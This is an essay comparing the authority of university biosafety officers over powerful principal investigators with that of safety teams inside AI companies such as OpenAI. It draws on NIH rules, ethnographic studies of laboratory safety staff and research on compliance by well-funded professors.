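# The authority of biosafety officers over star researchers, and of safety teams inside AI companies

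## The people and bodies involved

Biosafety officers work for universities and other research institutions, where they advise on, inspect and report on work with hazardous biological material. AI safety teams are company staff who test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and design safeguards. Both sometimes have to tell colleagues to change, delay or give up work they want to do. Some of those colleagues are star researchers, whose funding, reputation or rare skill makes the employer reluctant to lose or offend them. Examples are a professor who brings in large grants and a machine-learning researcher whom rival firms would pay heavily to hire. The question in both settings is whether safety staff can stop a star researcher from going ahead.

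The authority of biosafety officers and AI safety teams depends partly on who holds which formal powers. American biomedical laboratories follow rules first written nearly fifty years ago by a body that also funds much of the research. AI companies have mostly written their own rules, and only in the last few years.

### From proposal to laboratory bench

A principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who heads a laboratory, holds its grants and answers for its safety. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, sets the rules for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA (genetic material that scientists have joined together or made artificially). The current NIH Guidelines (NIH, 2024) make the PI responsible for full compliance on the institution's behalf. The PI must wait for approval before starting or modifying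 an experiment that requires it, and must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days.

According to the Guidelines, safe work "depends on the individual conducting such activities". The PI first decides which category an experiment belongs to. Some low-risk experiments are exempt. For others, the PI need only file a registration document when the work starts, and reviewers look at it afterwards. A PI who classifies an experiment carelessly or self-servingly can therefore start it before anyone else has examined it.

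The biosafety officer acts as an adviser. Under Arizona State University's *Policies and Procedures Manual* (2022), the officer reviews each application before the university's committee may consider it. The officer also performs or checks the risk assessment that determines how the laboratory must contain the material and what protective equipment its staff must wear.

The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is responsible for approval, and every institution bound by the Guidelines must set one up. It has at least five members, at least two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The committee independently assesses the containment the work needs, reviews the facilities and the training of the people involved, and approves projects that conform to the Guidelines. Arizona State also gives its committee the power to demand changes, refuse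 approval, and suspend or terminate research, though the committee may not always use these powers.

Most of the people who judge a PI's proposal are likely to be the PI's colleagues. At Arizona State, every committee member except the community representatives is on the faculty or staff, and the chair must be a working scientist with experience of biohazards. A university official appoints the members for renewable one-year terms and evaluates them annually. NIH bars members from reviewing projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest, but that rule does not cover a member who wants to stay on good terms with a powerful colleague. Outsiders can at least read the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, which NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post on a public website.

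Once the work is running, inspectors visit, usually from the environment, health and safety (EHS) office. This university department deals with all kinds of laboratory hazards, and biosafety officers often work there. At Arizona State, the EHS office helps the committee assess facilities, while the research integrity office handles the committee's paperwork.

NIH enforces the Guidelines through its funding. An institution that takes NIH funds for recombinant research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for the experiment. Arizona State warns its researchers that if an institution doesn't comply, NIH may suspend, limit or end its funding for any or all of the recombinant work on campus. Other laboratories can therefore lose their grants because of one PI's violation. That gives a university a strong motive to enforce the rules, and perhaps also to hide violations.

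A federal policy of July 2026 adds oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly defined as experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Institutions with federal life-science funding must create a separate review body and name a contact person, and principal investigators must attest that their proposals fall outside the definition, according to *Washington Update*, a bulletin from FASEB, a federation of American biological societies.

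### Biosafety levels

An experiment's biosafety level partly determines how much oversight it gets. The four levels combine work practices, protective equipment and building design, and each adds to the one below. Level 1 suits well-understood organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*. Most research on ordinary influenza viruses takes place at level 2, but NIH requires an enhanced form of level 3 for any virus carrying genes from the 1918 pandemic strain. A level 4 laboratory typically has its own building or sealed-off area with an airlock at the entrance, and staff may work in full-body suits with their own air supply, according to SafetySkills' *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*. The trade magazine Lab Manager stresses that the level depends on a risk assessment of the specific work, so the same organism can require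 different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration, and the choice can be disputed. For certain hybrid viruses that have a minority of their genes from dangerous bird flu, NIH lets a committee lower the level from enhanced 3 to 2 if its risk assessment supports the change and the virus has been through a separate federal exclusion process.

### When NIH requires a biosafety officer

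The level also affects whether an institution needs a biosafety officer. NIH requires one if the institution does recombinant research at level 3 or 4, grows modified organisms in volumes above 10 litres, or works with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. NIH (2024) announced the gene drive requirement in April of that year, to take effect on 30 September. A university whose recombinant work stays at level 2, in small volumes and without gene drives, can satisfy the Guidelines without a biosafety officer, however many laboratories it has.

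Where the requirement applies, the officer must sit on the IBC. The Guidelines list five duties:

- inspecting laboratories periodically, to ensure that staff rigorously follow the standards;
- reporting significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses to the committee and the institution, unless the PI has already done so;
- developing emergency plans for spills and contamination, and investigating accidents;
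- advising on laboratory security;
- giving PIs and the committee technical advice on safety procedures.

The list is open-ended, so an employer may add to it, but nothing on it lets the officer order a PI to stop. The officer inspects, advises, and reports to the committee and the institution, which then have their own duty to tell NIH. Any stronger power has to come from the employer. Arizona State, for example, lets its officer suspend work that poses an immediate threat to people or the environment. The officer must report the suspension at once to the committee, which then discusses it at a meeting.

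NIH plans to replace the Guidelines. The draft policy published with NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) would change when an institution needs an officer. Working with large volumes would no longer be enough to require one. But the policy would also cover unmodified human pathogens, so level 3 work on a natural microbe would now require an officer. An institution without an officer would have to give the duties to another official. Inspections would also cover whether a laboratory follows the conditions the committee attached to its approval. The draft still includes no power to halt work.

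The draft could nonetheless give some biosafety officers more power, because it would let a single committee member or a small group approve several kinds of lower-risk research on the committee's behalf. The current rules forbid a committee to delegate its reviews, as NIH (2026) notes in a side-by-side comparison of the two texts. Under the draft, an officer who is a committee member could hold the approval that a PI needs, whereas the officer now has one vote among several.

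In a June presentation, NIH (2026) said it aimed for a final version in autumn 2026. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after publication, so the April 2024 Guidelines still govern laboratories.

### From training run to release

At an AI company, research leads decide what kind of model to build and run its training. A safety team tests the model during development and again before release. An internal group of senior staff may then advise on the results, executives decide what to do about them, and a committee of the board may oversee the executives. The company sets out these steps in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt, and on who decides. Arrangements differ between companies, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published enough about its own to illustrate these roles.

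In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI assigned testing to a Preparedness team. The team reported regularly to a Safety Advisory Group, which drew on expertise from across the company to prepare executives and the board for safety decisions. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), named three kinds of ability to test for: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each had two thresholds. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed safeguards before release. In biology and chemistry, "High" meant that the model could meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat. If a model reached the "Critical" threshold, the company was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

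Under these rules, the advisory group could recommend safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders decided whether to adopt them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw those decisions. On paper this is a weaker position than that of an IBC, because a PI whose experiment needs prior approval cannot lawfully go ahead without the IBC's consent, or at least cannot do so without putting the university's NIH money at risk. An IBC also usually reviews a proposal, whereas pre-release testers examine a finished or nearly finished model on which the company has already spent the money.

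In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework, partly to meet new legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under the new document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it first adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The company also records why it accepts whatever risk is left, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

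By August OpenAI was calling its original 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, and it overhauled its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It also dissolved the Preparedness team and moved the work into other groups, according to a Financial Times report described in Goryachev (2026), *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*. The reorganisation may have been sensible, and the testing may not have suffered. But an AI company can break up the team that tests its models, and rewrite much of the framework the team works under, largely on its own decision, whereas a university that abolished its IBC could not keep its NIH funding for recombinant research.

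### Researchers and leaders

Comparing the two settings can make it easy to confuse safety staff's relationship with star researchers and their relationship with the leaders who employ both groups.

When a university biosafety officer has to restrain someone, it is usually a principal investigator (PI). If the PI refuses, the officer can appeal to the deans and the president, who have authority over both of them. These administrators rarely care about the details of one experiment, but they may care very much about keeping the scientist, so the officer's authority depends heavily on whether they will back the officer against the PI.

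A company safety team may face the same problem with a sought-after researcher who resents a delay. But executives decide whether to release a model, and the chief executive may want the release more than any researcher does. The safety team would then have to restrain the person it ultimately reports to, and only the board or someone outside the company could overrule that person.

When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, OpenAI gave seats to its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, also had seats, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The committee was meant to check the company's leaders, but it included the most senior of them alongside people who worked for him. Altman was off the committee by that September, and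 Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm, and governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Because its role is so broad, its independence from management matters much more than it would if it only settled disputes between testers and researchers.

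Some cases involve both researchers and leadership. A PI who dislikes a ruling can complain to a dean, and the officer must then deal with the dean. A chief scientist is both a star researcher and a member of the leadership. Still, evidence about authority over researchers has to be read separately from evidence about authority over leadership. A survey showing that professors ignore safety inspectors would be weak evidence about whether a chief executive will hold back a product. The remedies also differ. Firm support from leadership may be all a biosafety officer needs against a stubborn PI, but a safety team that disagrees with leadership cannot rely on that support.

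## The difference between having authority and being obeyed

Arizona State's biosafety officer may suspend work that poses an immediate threat. This is formal authority, a right to give instructions, granted by the law or the employer. But a researcher who is told to stop an experiment may comply, argue, or stop and then resume once the officer leaves. The response depends partly on relational authority, the capacity to get people to follow instructions voluntarily. Safety staff build this through their earlier dealings with those people.

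*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of university safety staff who had about the same formal authority but very different amounts of relational authority. It also shows why neither kind of authority should be confused with expertise, status or leverage.

One biosafety officer in the study read the latest journal articles before reviewing an experiment with a new vector, an organism that carries a pathogen between hosts. But when a graduate student asked where to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, an officer gave the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions. Researchers noticed that knowing the science did not make the officers useful in the lab.

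Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others. A professor introduced a member of the radiation safety staff to the laboratory by saying, "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit." Mike had the authority to announce the new waste rules, but the professor could mock him in front of the people who had to follow them.

Leverage depends on what the institution would lose. A PI who could move a large grant to another university has leverage over the dean, even if colleagues think the PI's science is mediocre.

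### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

Huising did fieldwork at "Eastern University", a pseudonym for a large research university in the eastern United States with more than 500 laboratories. For the first four months, Huising followed both groups five days a week, helping to collect waste, deliver supplies and inspect laboratories. Over the next 22 months, Huising returned for several days a month. In all, Huising conducted 61 interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations.

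The biosafety officers oversaw biological materials and the radiation safety staff oversaw radioisotopes, the radioactive substances that researchers use to trace molecules. Both groups trained researchers, helped them get permission for their work, and had to keep the university within the law. Everyone in both groups had at least a bachelor's degree, and most had a master's. The head of each group also chaired the committee that approved work with its materials. The NIH Guidelines require only that a biosafety officer sit on the committee, so the chief biosafety officer's formal position was stronger than it had to be.

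Huising concentrated on 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so the same PIs, students and technicians dealt with both groups.

The radiation staff did all of their group's work themselves. They delivered supplies, collected waste, calibrated Geiger counters and wiped floors and sinks to test for contamination, which took them into each laboratory two or three times a month. The biosafety officers kept the tasks that called for scientific and legal knowledge. They left the chores that don't need a professional's training, which hospital staff call "scut work", to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories. They visited about once a year, by arrangement, to inspect and train. Huising traces this difference to the preferences of the people who founded the groups, in 1949 and 1977.

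For decades the difference seemed not to matter. Then federal environmental inspectors visited in 1999 and recorded more than 3,000 violations, nearly all minor, according to *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance* (2021), a set of excerpts from a related paper by Huising and the sociologist Susan Silbey, published by the American Chemical Society's chemical safety division (DCHAS). The inspectors were alarmed that nobody could explain who was responsible for what. Eastern agreed to set up a management system to move everyday responsibility for compliance from the specialists to the academic departments. Departments hired coordinators, the university appointed new managers, and researchers now had somewhere to take their complaints.

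Researchers raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 of which reached managers. None of their seven complaints about the radiation staff went beyond the laboratory.

Both groups told researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and both drew complaints, because researchers hated the rule. One protested that people would have to get up and close the doors about 40 times a day. When the complaint about the biosafety officers' rule reached the managers, the coordinators asked which regulation required it. No regulation did, as the officers had made the rule on their own professional judgement. The university changed the policy and replaced every sign at biosafety level 2 that told people to keep the door closed. "This undercut our authority," one officer told Huising.

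Other complaints weakened the officers more. Managers made them write down their procedures for treating waste, setting up laboratories and rating risks, which let departments oversee much of the work without the officers. Managers also gave responsibility for disposing of biological "sharps", such as needles and broken glass, to the radiation staff, who had asked for extra people and money in return. A companion paper, *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* (Huising, 2014), describes how managers and others went through the experts' established practices one at a time and relabelled them as problems, although most had worked well.

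Eastern could also impose much heavier penalties. After a very serious incident, it could suspend a laboratory's funds, close the laboratory or dismiss the people involved. But the committee that designed the system struggled to decide who would tell a professor that the laboratory was dirty. It settled on a chain of responsibility that ran from the professor up through the academic hierarchy and left out the safety staff. According to DCHAS, very few incidents moved up the scale of seriousness. Compliance depended almost entirely on how safety staff and researchers dealt with each other long before anyone considered a penalty.

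### How the radiation staff won compliance

The chores gave the radiation staff a reason to be in the laboratory unannounced, outside inspections. People got used to the staff and kept working as usual.

The visits taught them how each laboratory ran. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise describes proficiency in biosafety as gained chiefly on the job. One radiation specialist with 40 years at Eastern told Huising that laboratories have "a rhythm and a mood". When people looked tense, they might be close to publishing or to a major discovery, and he visited more often because they made mistakes then. The staff also learned which infractions were ordinary. Researchers everywhere hide coffee cups in drawers, and the radiation staff dealt with this on the spot. But a biosafety officer who found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the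 holidays treated it as a serious breach and went straight to the PI.

The radiation staff knew what researchers needed, so they could do them favours. At one biology department meeting, professors spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside technicians to move their chemicals and biological materials to new laboratories. The radiation specialist then said he needed only five minutes. His team would survey, pack and move everything, provided the laboratories stopped using radioactive material two days beforehand. Afterwards, a faculty member and an administrator thanked him and said he was the only one who ever stuck up for them. His colleagues lent their laboratory space to a demanding professor during a renovation, and the most senior of them climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters. None of this required expertise in radiation, but researchers felt they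 owed something in return.

The staff drew on that goodwill when they had to correct people. A radiation specialist once found a contaminated needle in an ordinary waste bag, where it could have stabbed someone. The researcher complained that the training had been confusing. The specialist listened for several minutes, told her to move the sharps to a proper container, and left her the supplies to do it. Within a week his group had retrained the laboratory, and managers never heard about the needle. The biosafety officers responded to similar mistakes with formal reprimands at the annual inspection. Many researchers really were confused about which waste went where, and they took their anger to the managers.

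Correcting researchers often involved a lot of listening. When a radiation specialist found a door open, everyone in the room would start complaining about the rule. He agreed that it was a nuisance, and they believed him because he had to get his own carts through the same doors. One researcher said she would try to keep the door closed. He told her with a grin that he was watching her, and over the next two days he looked in to check.

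### Which rules scientists follow

Scientists follow some safety rules even when no officer is around, so good compliance doesn't always show that the officer has authority. Evans and Silbey (2021), in *Co-Opting Regulation*, examined this in a 41-person university laboratory that studied blood diseases and cancer. Joelle Evans spent about two and a half days a week there for 17 months, learning safe practice much as a newcomer would. Evans and Silbey collected 230 events involving hazardous materials, from spills to conversations, and identified 33 recurring safety practices.

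They then asked what each practice protected. Regulations mostly address harm to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists also worried that contamination could ruin weeks of experiments, and that careless colleagues could destroy the trust people need when they work beside one another's viruses and isotopes.

For 15 of the 33 practices, the scientists saw all four risks and expected everyone to comply every time. It made little difference whether the rule came from the law or the laboratory. When a postdoctoral researcher found a radioactive spill in an oven, he checked the logbook that the law requires users of radioisotopes to sign. Nobody had signed it, so he emailed the whole laboratory. Colleagues started wearing radiation badges they normally left off, and the person responsible eventually came forward and had to repeat the training. The logbook's official purpose was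 to satisfy outside authorities, but the scientists used it to police one another.

When fewer risks were involved, the scientists used their own judgement. A laboratory coat mainly protects the wearer, and experienced scientists put one on only for work they considered especially hazardous, so others who saw the coat also knew to keep clear. They teased newcomers who always wore one, although the senior scientist made newcomers wear one in the room where people handled the most dangerous material. Where the regulations gave no detailed method, the scientists devised their own. One technician learned to cap and uncap dozens of tubes with two fingers so that less toxic vapour would escape.

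They obeyed three of the rules mainly for show. Fire regulations required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, so before each annual inspection the senior scientist went round with a marked stick and took down whatever was stacked too high. Clutter gradually built up again afterwards.

Evans and Silbey counted a risk as present when the laboratory's members acknowledged it, so their explanation is partly circular, because it amounts to saying that scientists follow rules about dangers they already take seriously. The explanation still helps predict where a biosafety officer will meet resistance. A rule that also keeps experiments clean needs little enforcement, but scientists' own motives are likely to count against an order to stop an experiment, which protects people or the environment but directly disrupts their work. The scientists often avoided even temporary halts by cleaning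 up spills themselves, since calling the safety staff usually interrupted work and exposed whoever had caused the spill as incompetent.

### Limits of the evidence

Huising measured complaints and the safety staff's control over their own work, neither of which measures safety. Before the management system arrived, Eastern's records showed no difference between the two groups in accidents or failures, and the radiation staff's private corrections left no record. Researchers may therefore have followed the radiation rules no better than the biosafety rules, and only minded them less. The complaints also mattered only because managers were collecting them and wanted to take over the experts' work. At a university without such a management system, a distant biosafety officer might carry on undisturbed for years, as Eastern's had.

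The study also covered only one university, and the two styles of work were not randomly assigned. Comparing the same 71 laboratories rules out the explanation that the biosafety officers had more difficult researchers, but the materials differed. Huising considered the two groups' legal mandates equivalent, yet the radiation committee was registered with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal regulator, which may have discouraged researchers from challenging its rules. Researchers' scientific fields may also matter. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, found that biologists and chemists respond to laboratory regulation in distinctive ways.

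Research outside laboratories gives the account some support. DiBenigno (2020), in *Rapid Relationality*, studied 56 pairings of US Army commanders with the mental health professionals who treated their soldiers. The professionals needed the commanders to follow their recommendations but had no formal authority over them. Those who gained influence did so quickly, before a serious conflict or a run of small ones could spoil the relationship. Some had to work harder for the same influence, depending on personal characteristics such as gender. By contrast, Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes a survey-based study of contract managers who had no personal ties in the companies that hired them. The successful ones used their position as outsiders to get things done.

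The larger gap is that nobody in the study tried to stop a famous professor's most important project. The complaints at Eastern concerned things like waste, doors, eyewash stations and paperwork. The biggest sacrifice Huising describes the radiation staff requesting was the two days without radioactive material, and the laboratories got a free move in exchange. A PI who gladly closes a door for a friendly inspector might still go to the dean if the same inspector threatened a year's work. Huising noted that PIs had complete control of their laboratories and could ignore the radiation staff.

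Closeness to scientists might even make safety staff less willing to say no. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey followed Eastern's new coordinators, whose job was to keep the laboratories in order from day to day. The coordinators aimed to keep them, in the paper's words, "close to compliant rather than compliant", and worked out compromises that let research go on. This was often sensible, because the rules were vague and buildings were short of space. City regulations called for clear corridors, for example, but freezers and bicycles lined the walls, and a safety specialist could only judge each corridor on its merits. Then a city inspector, who didn't need the scientists' friendship, emptied an entire building until he was satisfied that its corridors were clear enough. The scientists, worried about losing more research time, begged the coordinators to find out what would pass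 the next inspection.

The radiation staff also had their own reasons to keep researchers happy, since managers had no opening to interfere unless researchers complained. People in that position may overlook a problem, or settle it quietly when they should report it to someone higher up.

Staff who keep their distance from researchers, however, may never learn about work they should refuse. One junior biosafety officer at Eastern asked the waste contractors to tell him when a laboratory first put out sharps containers, and he discovered several that were working with pathogens without his group's knowledge. A senior colleague thought this was unnecessary because the rules already required laboratories to register. A university could try to get the benefits of both closeness and distance by having some staff work alongside researchers every day and giving the power to refuse to others who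 don't depend on the researchers' goodwill. Neither study tested that arrangement.

### Daily presence at an AI company

An AI safety team is in much the same position as Eastern's biosafety officers if it sees a model only when it is nearly finished, runs its tests and sends in a report. To be present every day, the team would sit with the researchers who train the model, go to their planning meetings and read the records of training runs. It would probably also take on dull jobs that researchers are glad to give up, such as maintaining test software or checking data. The team could then learn early that a project was behind schedule or that someone had skipped a check, and could settle many small disagreements before it had to ask for a costly delay.

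The closest evidence concerns AI ethics staff, who try to reduce harms such as unfairness or loss of privacy in a company's products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people in such jobs. They generally found product teams agreeable, and one said everybody was happy to help. But the ethics workers lacked authority and resources, and product teams were liable to leave a concern unaddressed if dealing with it might delay a launch. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships the ethics workers relied on. Those who spoke out about possible harms took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

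This suggests that friendly relations may achieve little without formal authority. Eastern's radiation staff could be relaxed about an open door partly because everyone knew that a laboratory needed a licence to use radioisotopes. The ethics workers had no comparable requirement to rely on.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These ethics staff too had little authority over products and depended on informal relationships. They made the most headway when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, and found broader ethical concerns much harder to advance. Similarly, Evans and Silbey found that laboratory scientists most readily accepted the rules that also protected their own work. To avoid arguing each case from scratch,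 the ethics staff tried to build their checks into their companies' formal process for releasing products.

These were ethics staff, many of them working on ordinary consumer products. A team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons may be taken more seriously. Some AI companies also give safety staff more formal authority. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties included approving relevant decisions to train or deploy a model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The evaluators could not tell whether this officer helped make the decisions or independently checked them.

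A safety team in a dispute with executives needs good relations with them as well as with researchers. DiBenigno's findings suggest building those relations well before there is a launch date to argue about.

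## Whether high-status researchers comply less

Huising compared two groups of safety staff who dealt with the same researchers. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) instead compared researchers who dealt with the same safety staff, using inspection records from a large research university in the eastern United States. Laboratories with more research money had somewhat more safety violations. Tenured professors' laboratories also had more violations than untenured professors', but money may explain most or all of that gap.

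### What the inspectors recorded

The records cover 236 laboratories in nine departments from 2006 to 2010. Department coordinators inspected the laboratories twice a year using the same template, then sent each PI the findings with instructions to fix the problems. They recorded 5,057 violations, including untidiness, mismanaged chemical waste, faulty fume hoods (ventilated cabinets that remove toxic vapour) and missing lab coats. Laboratories averaged 6.6 violations a year.

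Basbug and colleagues measured a PI's status by tenure, which makes a professor hard to dismiss. Tenured PIs ran 182 of the laboratories and untenured PIs ran 54. The researchers measured power by the research money each PI managed in a year, because universities rely on the funds professors bring in.

The researchers expected tenured PIs to have more violations, although the opposite was plausible, since untenured PIs under pressure to publish might skimp on safety while tenured ones could spend more time on it. Tenured PIs' laboratories had 2.27 more violations a year than untenured PIs' laboratories. Because tenured PIs may run different kinds of laboratory, the researchers adjusted for the number of people in the laboratory, its publications, its department and the year, and for the PI's age, sex, race, country of origin, doctoral university and time at the institution. After these adjustments,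 the difference was 2.91 violations a year, which is large compared with the average of 6.6.

When the researchers also adjusted for funding, the gap disappeared. The estimate fell to −0.82, or slightly fewer violations for tenured PIs, but the margin of error ran from nearly six fewer to four more. Tenured PIs tend to have more money, so funding may explain the earlier gap. Despite the paper's title, the data can't show whether tenure itself matters.

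Funding, measured in logged dollars, had a statistically significant coefficient of 0.66. The researchers must have used natural logarithms, because the average of 13.44 would then mean about $690,000 per laboratory, while base 10 would make it about $27 trillion. Doubling a laboratory's funding adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm, so a laboratory with $1.38 million a year would have about 0.46 more violations per year than an otherwise similar one with $690,000. A laboratory with ten times the funding would have about 1.5 more. Even these modest estimates are uncertain, since the effect of doubling could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.9 violations.

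These estimates depend heavily on comparing one PI's laboratory with another's, and rich and poor laboratories may differ in ways that nobody measured, such as the age of the building or the PI's temperament. Basbug and colleagues therefore also compared each laboratory only with itself in other years, which rules out the effect of anything that stayed the same throughout. This gave a funding coefficient of 0.80, so a laboratory whose funding doubled would have about 0.55 more violations a year. The researchers counted this as confirming that violations rise with a PI's funding, but the result was only marginally significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10). If funding made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. The estimate is somewhat reassuring because it is close to the one from comparing different laboratories, but it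 is weak evidence by itself.

The researchers got clearer results when they sorted laboratories into funding bands, again comparing each laboratory with itself. A laboratory had 5.6 more violations in years when its funding was in the university's top 5% than in years when it was below the median. Laboratories just above the median showed no clear increase. Few laboratories can have moved from the bottom half to the top 5% within five years, so the 5.6 figure probably depends on a few cases. Still, the results suggest that the problem is concentrated among the best-funded PIs.

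Funding also seemed to matter more than scientific reputation. The researchers found an h-index for 55 of the PIs, which is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Among these PIs, more funding was still associated with more violations, but the h-index had no detectable relationship with them. The group is small, but the result fits an explanation based on leverage better than one based on fame.

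### Other reasons for the difference

More money buys more people and more experiments, which create more opportunities to break a rule. When Basbug and colleagues compared different laboratories, they adjusted for headcount and publications, and funding still mattered. But they had no data on how many rooms, fume hoods or chemical containers each laboratory had. When they compared each laboratory with itself over time, they adjusted for publications but not for headcount. A PI who won a grant and hired several students could therefore have accumulated more violations without becoming less willing to comply.

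Huising and Silbey found this kind of crowding at Eastern. According to DCHAS, PIs with growing budgets hired more students and technicians than they had benches for. Labs there also couldn't fix some of the most common violations themselves. Only the university's facilities office could repair a broken eyewash or the sliding window on a fume hood, and it was notoriously behind with its work. A PI with more equipment would have more of it waiting for repair.

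The violation count also gives a messy bench the same weight as a faulty fume hood. A professor with nine violations for clutter and missing signs may run a safer laboratory than a beginner whose only violation is a broken hood. Basbug and colleagues did not test whether well-funded laboratories had more accidents or more serious violations.

Another possibility is that successful PIs are often away. In the interviews, safety staff described professors who spent their time on funders and outside audiences and left crowded laboratories to other people. The researchers had no record of how often each PI was present, so they couldn't adjust for it. They treat inattention as one of the effects of power, citing experiments in which powerful people concentrated on their own goals and ignored whatever seemed irrelevant to them. But a university still needs to know whether a PI is absent or indifferent,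 because an absent PI may only need a deputy with real authority over the laboratory, whereas one who reads the report and doesn't care needs pressure to comply.

The inspectors' own behaviour could have distorted the figures. The true gap is larger than the recorded one if they hesitated to write up powerful professors, and smaller if they inspected more closely the laboratories that had dismissed their concerns before.

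The results come from only one university, in the early years of its safety management system, when compliance may have been unusually weak. That university may even be Eastern. Silbey studied both, and both are research universities in the eastern United States that built a management system to satisfy federal environmental regulators and relied on department coordinators. If they are the same place, the two studies agree partly because they describe the same people.

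The inspections also covered every kind of laboratory hazard, and the published figures don't separate out the biological ones. A PI can ignore an inspection report but can't get an IBC's approval for an experiment by ignoring the committee. Resistance to biosafety rules might therefore take other forms, such as understating an experiment's risks on the application, and the study has no data on these. It also concerns tidying, equipment and protective clothing, so it can't show how a star researcher would respond to an order to give up an experiment.

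### How professors put inspectors off

The inspection records can't show why a violation went uncorrected, so Basbug and colleagues relied on 105 interviews with coordinators and central safety staff. They did some during the inspection years and others between 2017 and 2019, after finding the pattern in the records. They didn't interview PIs about the same events, so the accounts come entirely from people who had reason to be frustrated.

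One coordinator described a laboratory that had the same violations for several years. The coordinator would go through the list with the student or technician responsible for safety, then return a few weeks later to find that nothing had changed. When the department's safety committee eventually stepped in, the PI said he had kept getting the findings but hadn't thought they were important. Under pressure from the committee, he began to ask questions, and the coordinator could cite the regulation or university policy behind each request. The laboratory improved somewhat, though the coordinator still had to keep prodding it.

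Professors could also delegate safety entirely. One who held a prestigious chair left it to her laboratory manager, who made safety training his lowest priority and told the coordinator that it wasn't going to happen. "She's sort of untouchable," the coordinator said of the professor. A good manager may handle safety better than the PI would, but students and managers take their priorities from the PI, so a coordinator who can't reach the PI has nobody to appeal to inside the laboratory.

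Other PIs objected to the inspector. One coordinator emailed a professor a list of problems under his own name, and "it really hit the fan" because the professor wanted to know who he was. Another coordinator received a long and rather vicious email insisting that the problems he had recorded did not exist. Basbug and colleagues sort such responses into denying that the rules matter, disputing the findings and delegating the repairs. They couldn't say how common each response was, and they stress that only a small part of the faculty behaved this way.

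The researchers say coordinators got results from unresponsive professors only with the support of other faculty, but in one of their own examples a coordinator managed alone. A department head had repeatedly failed to take his annual online safety training, so the coordinator made an appointment, sat beside him and guided him through it for two hours. The professor complained about parts of the course, learned some things about chemical waste, and suggested better ways of handling biological waste. Eastern's radiation staff worked in a similar way. Everyone else took the course without help, however, and a university could give this much of a coordinator's time to only a few people.

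When persuasion failed, the university could send warning letters. After a laboratory had failed several inspections, the university sent a third letter threatening to close it and warning that federal law would require the university to notify any federal agency funding the work. Staff said this letter always got a response. According to its records, the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, although it had closed some for financial misconduct or scientific fraud.

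The threat may have worked so well that the university never needed to carry it out. Or the university may have been willing to stop a professor's work over money or fraud but not over safety, and been lucky that nobody tested the threat. Either way, the PIs could evidently fix the problems once they had a strong enough reason, which suggests that crowding and slow repairs weren't the only causes.

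### How a university sets penalties for its professors

Threatening a professor is easier if the university has already decided what it will do and when. At Eastern, the agreement with federal environmental regulators required the university to list the consequences for poor performance. Huising and Silbey watched the committee that wrote the list. Academic leaders, the university's attorney, the safety staff, and faculty and laboratory managers negotiated for hundreds of hours to agree on the manual for the whole system, according to DCHAS.

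Many scientists feared that the system would automatically turn small lapses into serious cases. One professor said nobody wanted it to resemble police surveillance, because students more or less live in laboratories. The committee therefore allowed plenty of discretion. Anyone who noticed a minor problem was to talk to the person responsible and correct it on the spot. They wrote it down only if they were carrying out an official inspection, and the results of each laboratory's weekly self-inspections stayed out of the central database.

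After a moderately serious incident, the university could issue a warning, order a review by colleagues, require a written plan to prevent a repeat, or suspend the activity until the plan was ready. After a very serious one, the measures short of closing the laboratory or dismissing anyone also included calling those involved before a committee and restricting their right to buy and use hazardous materials.

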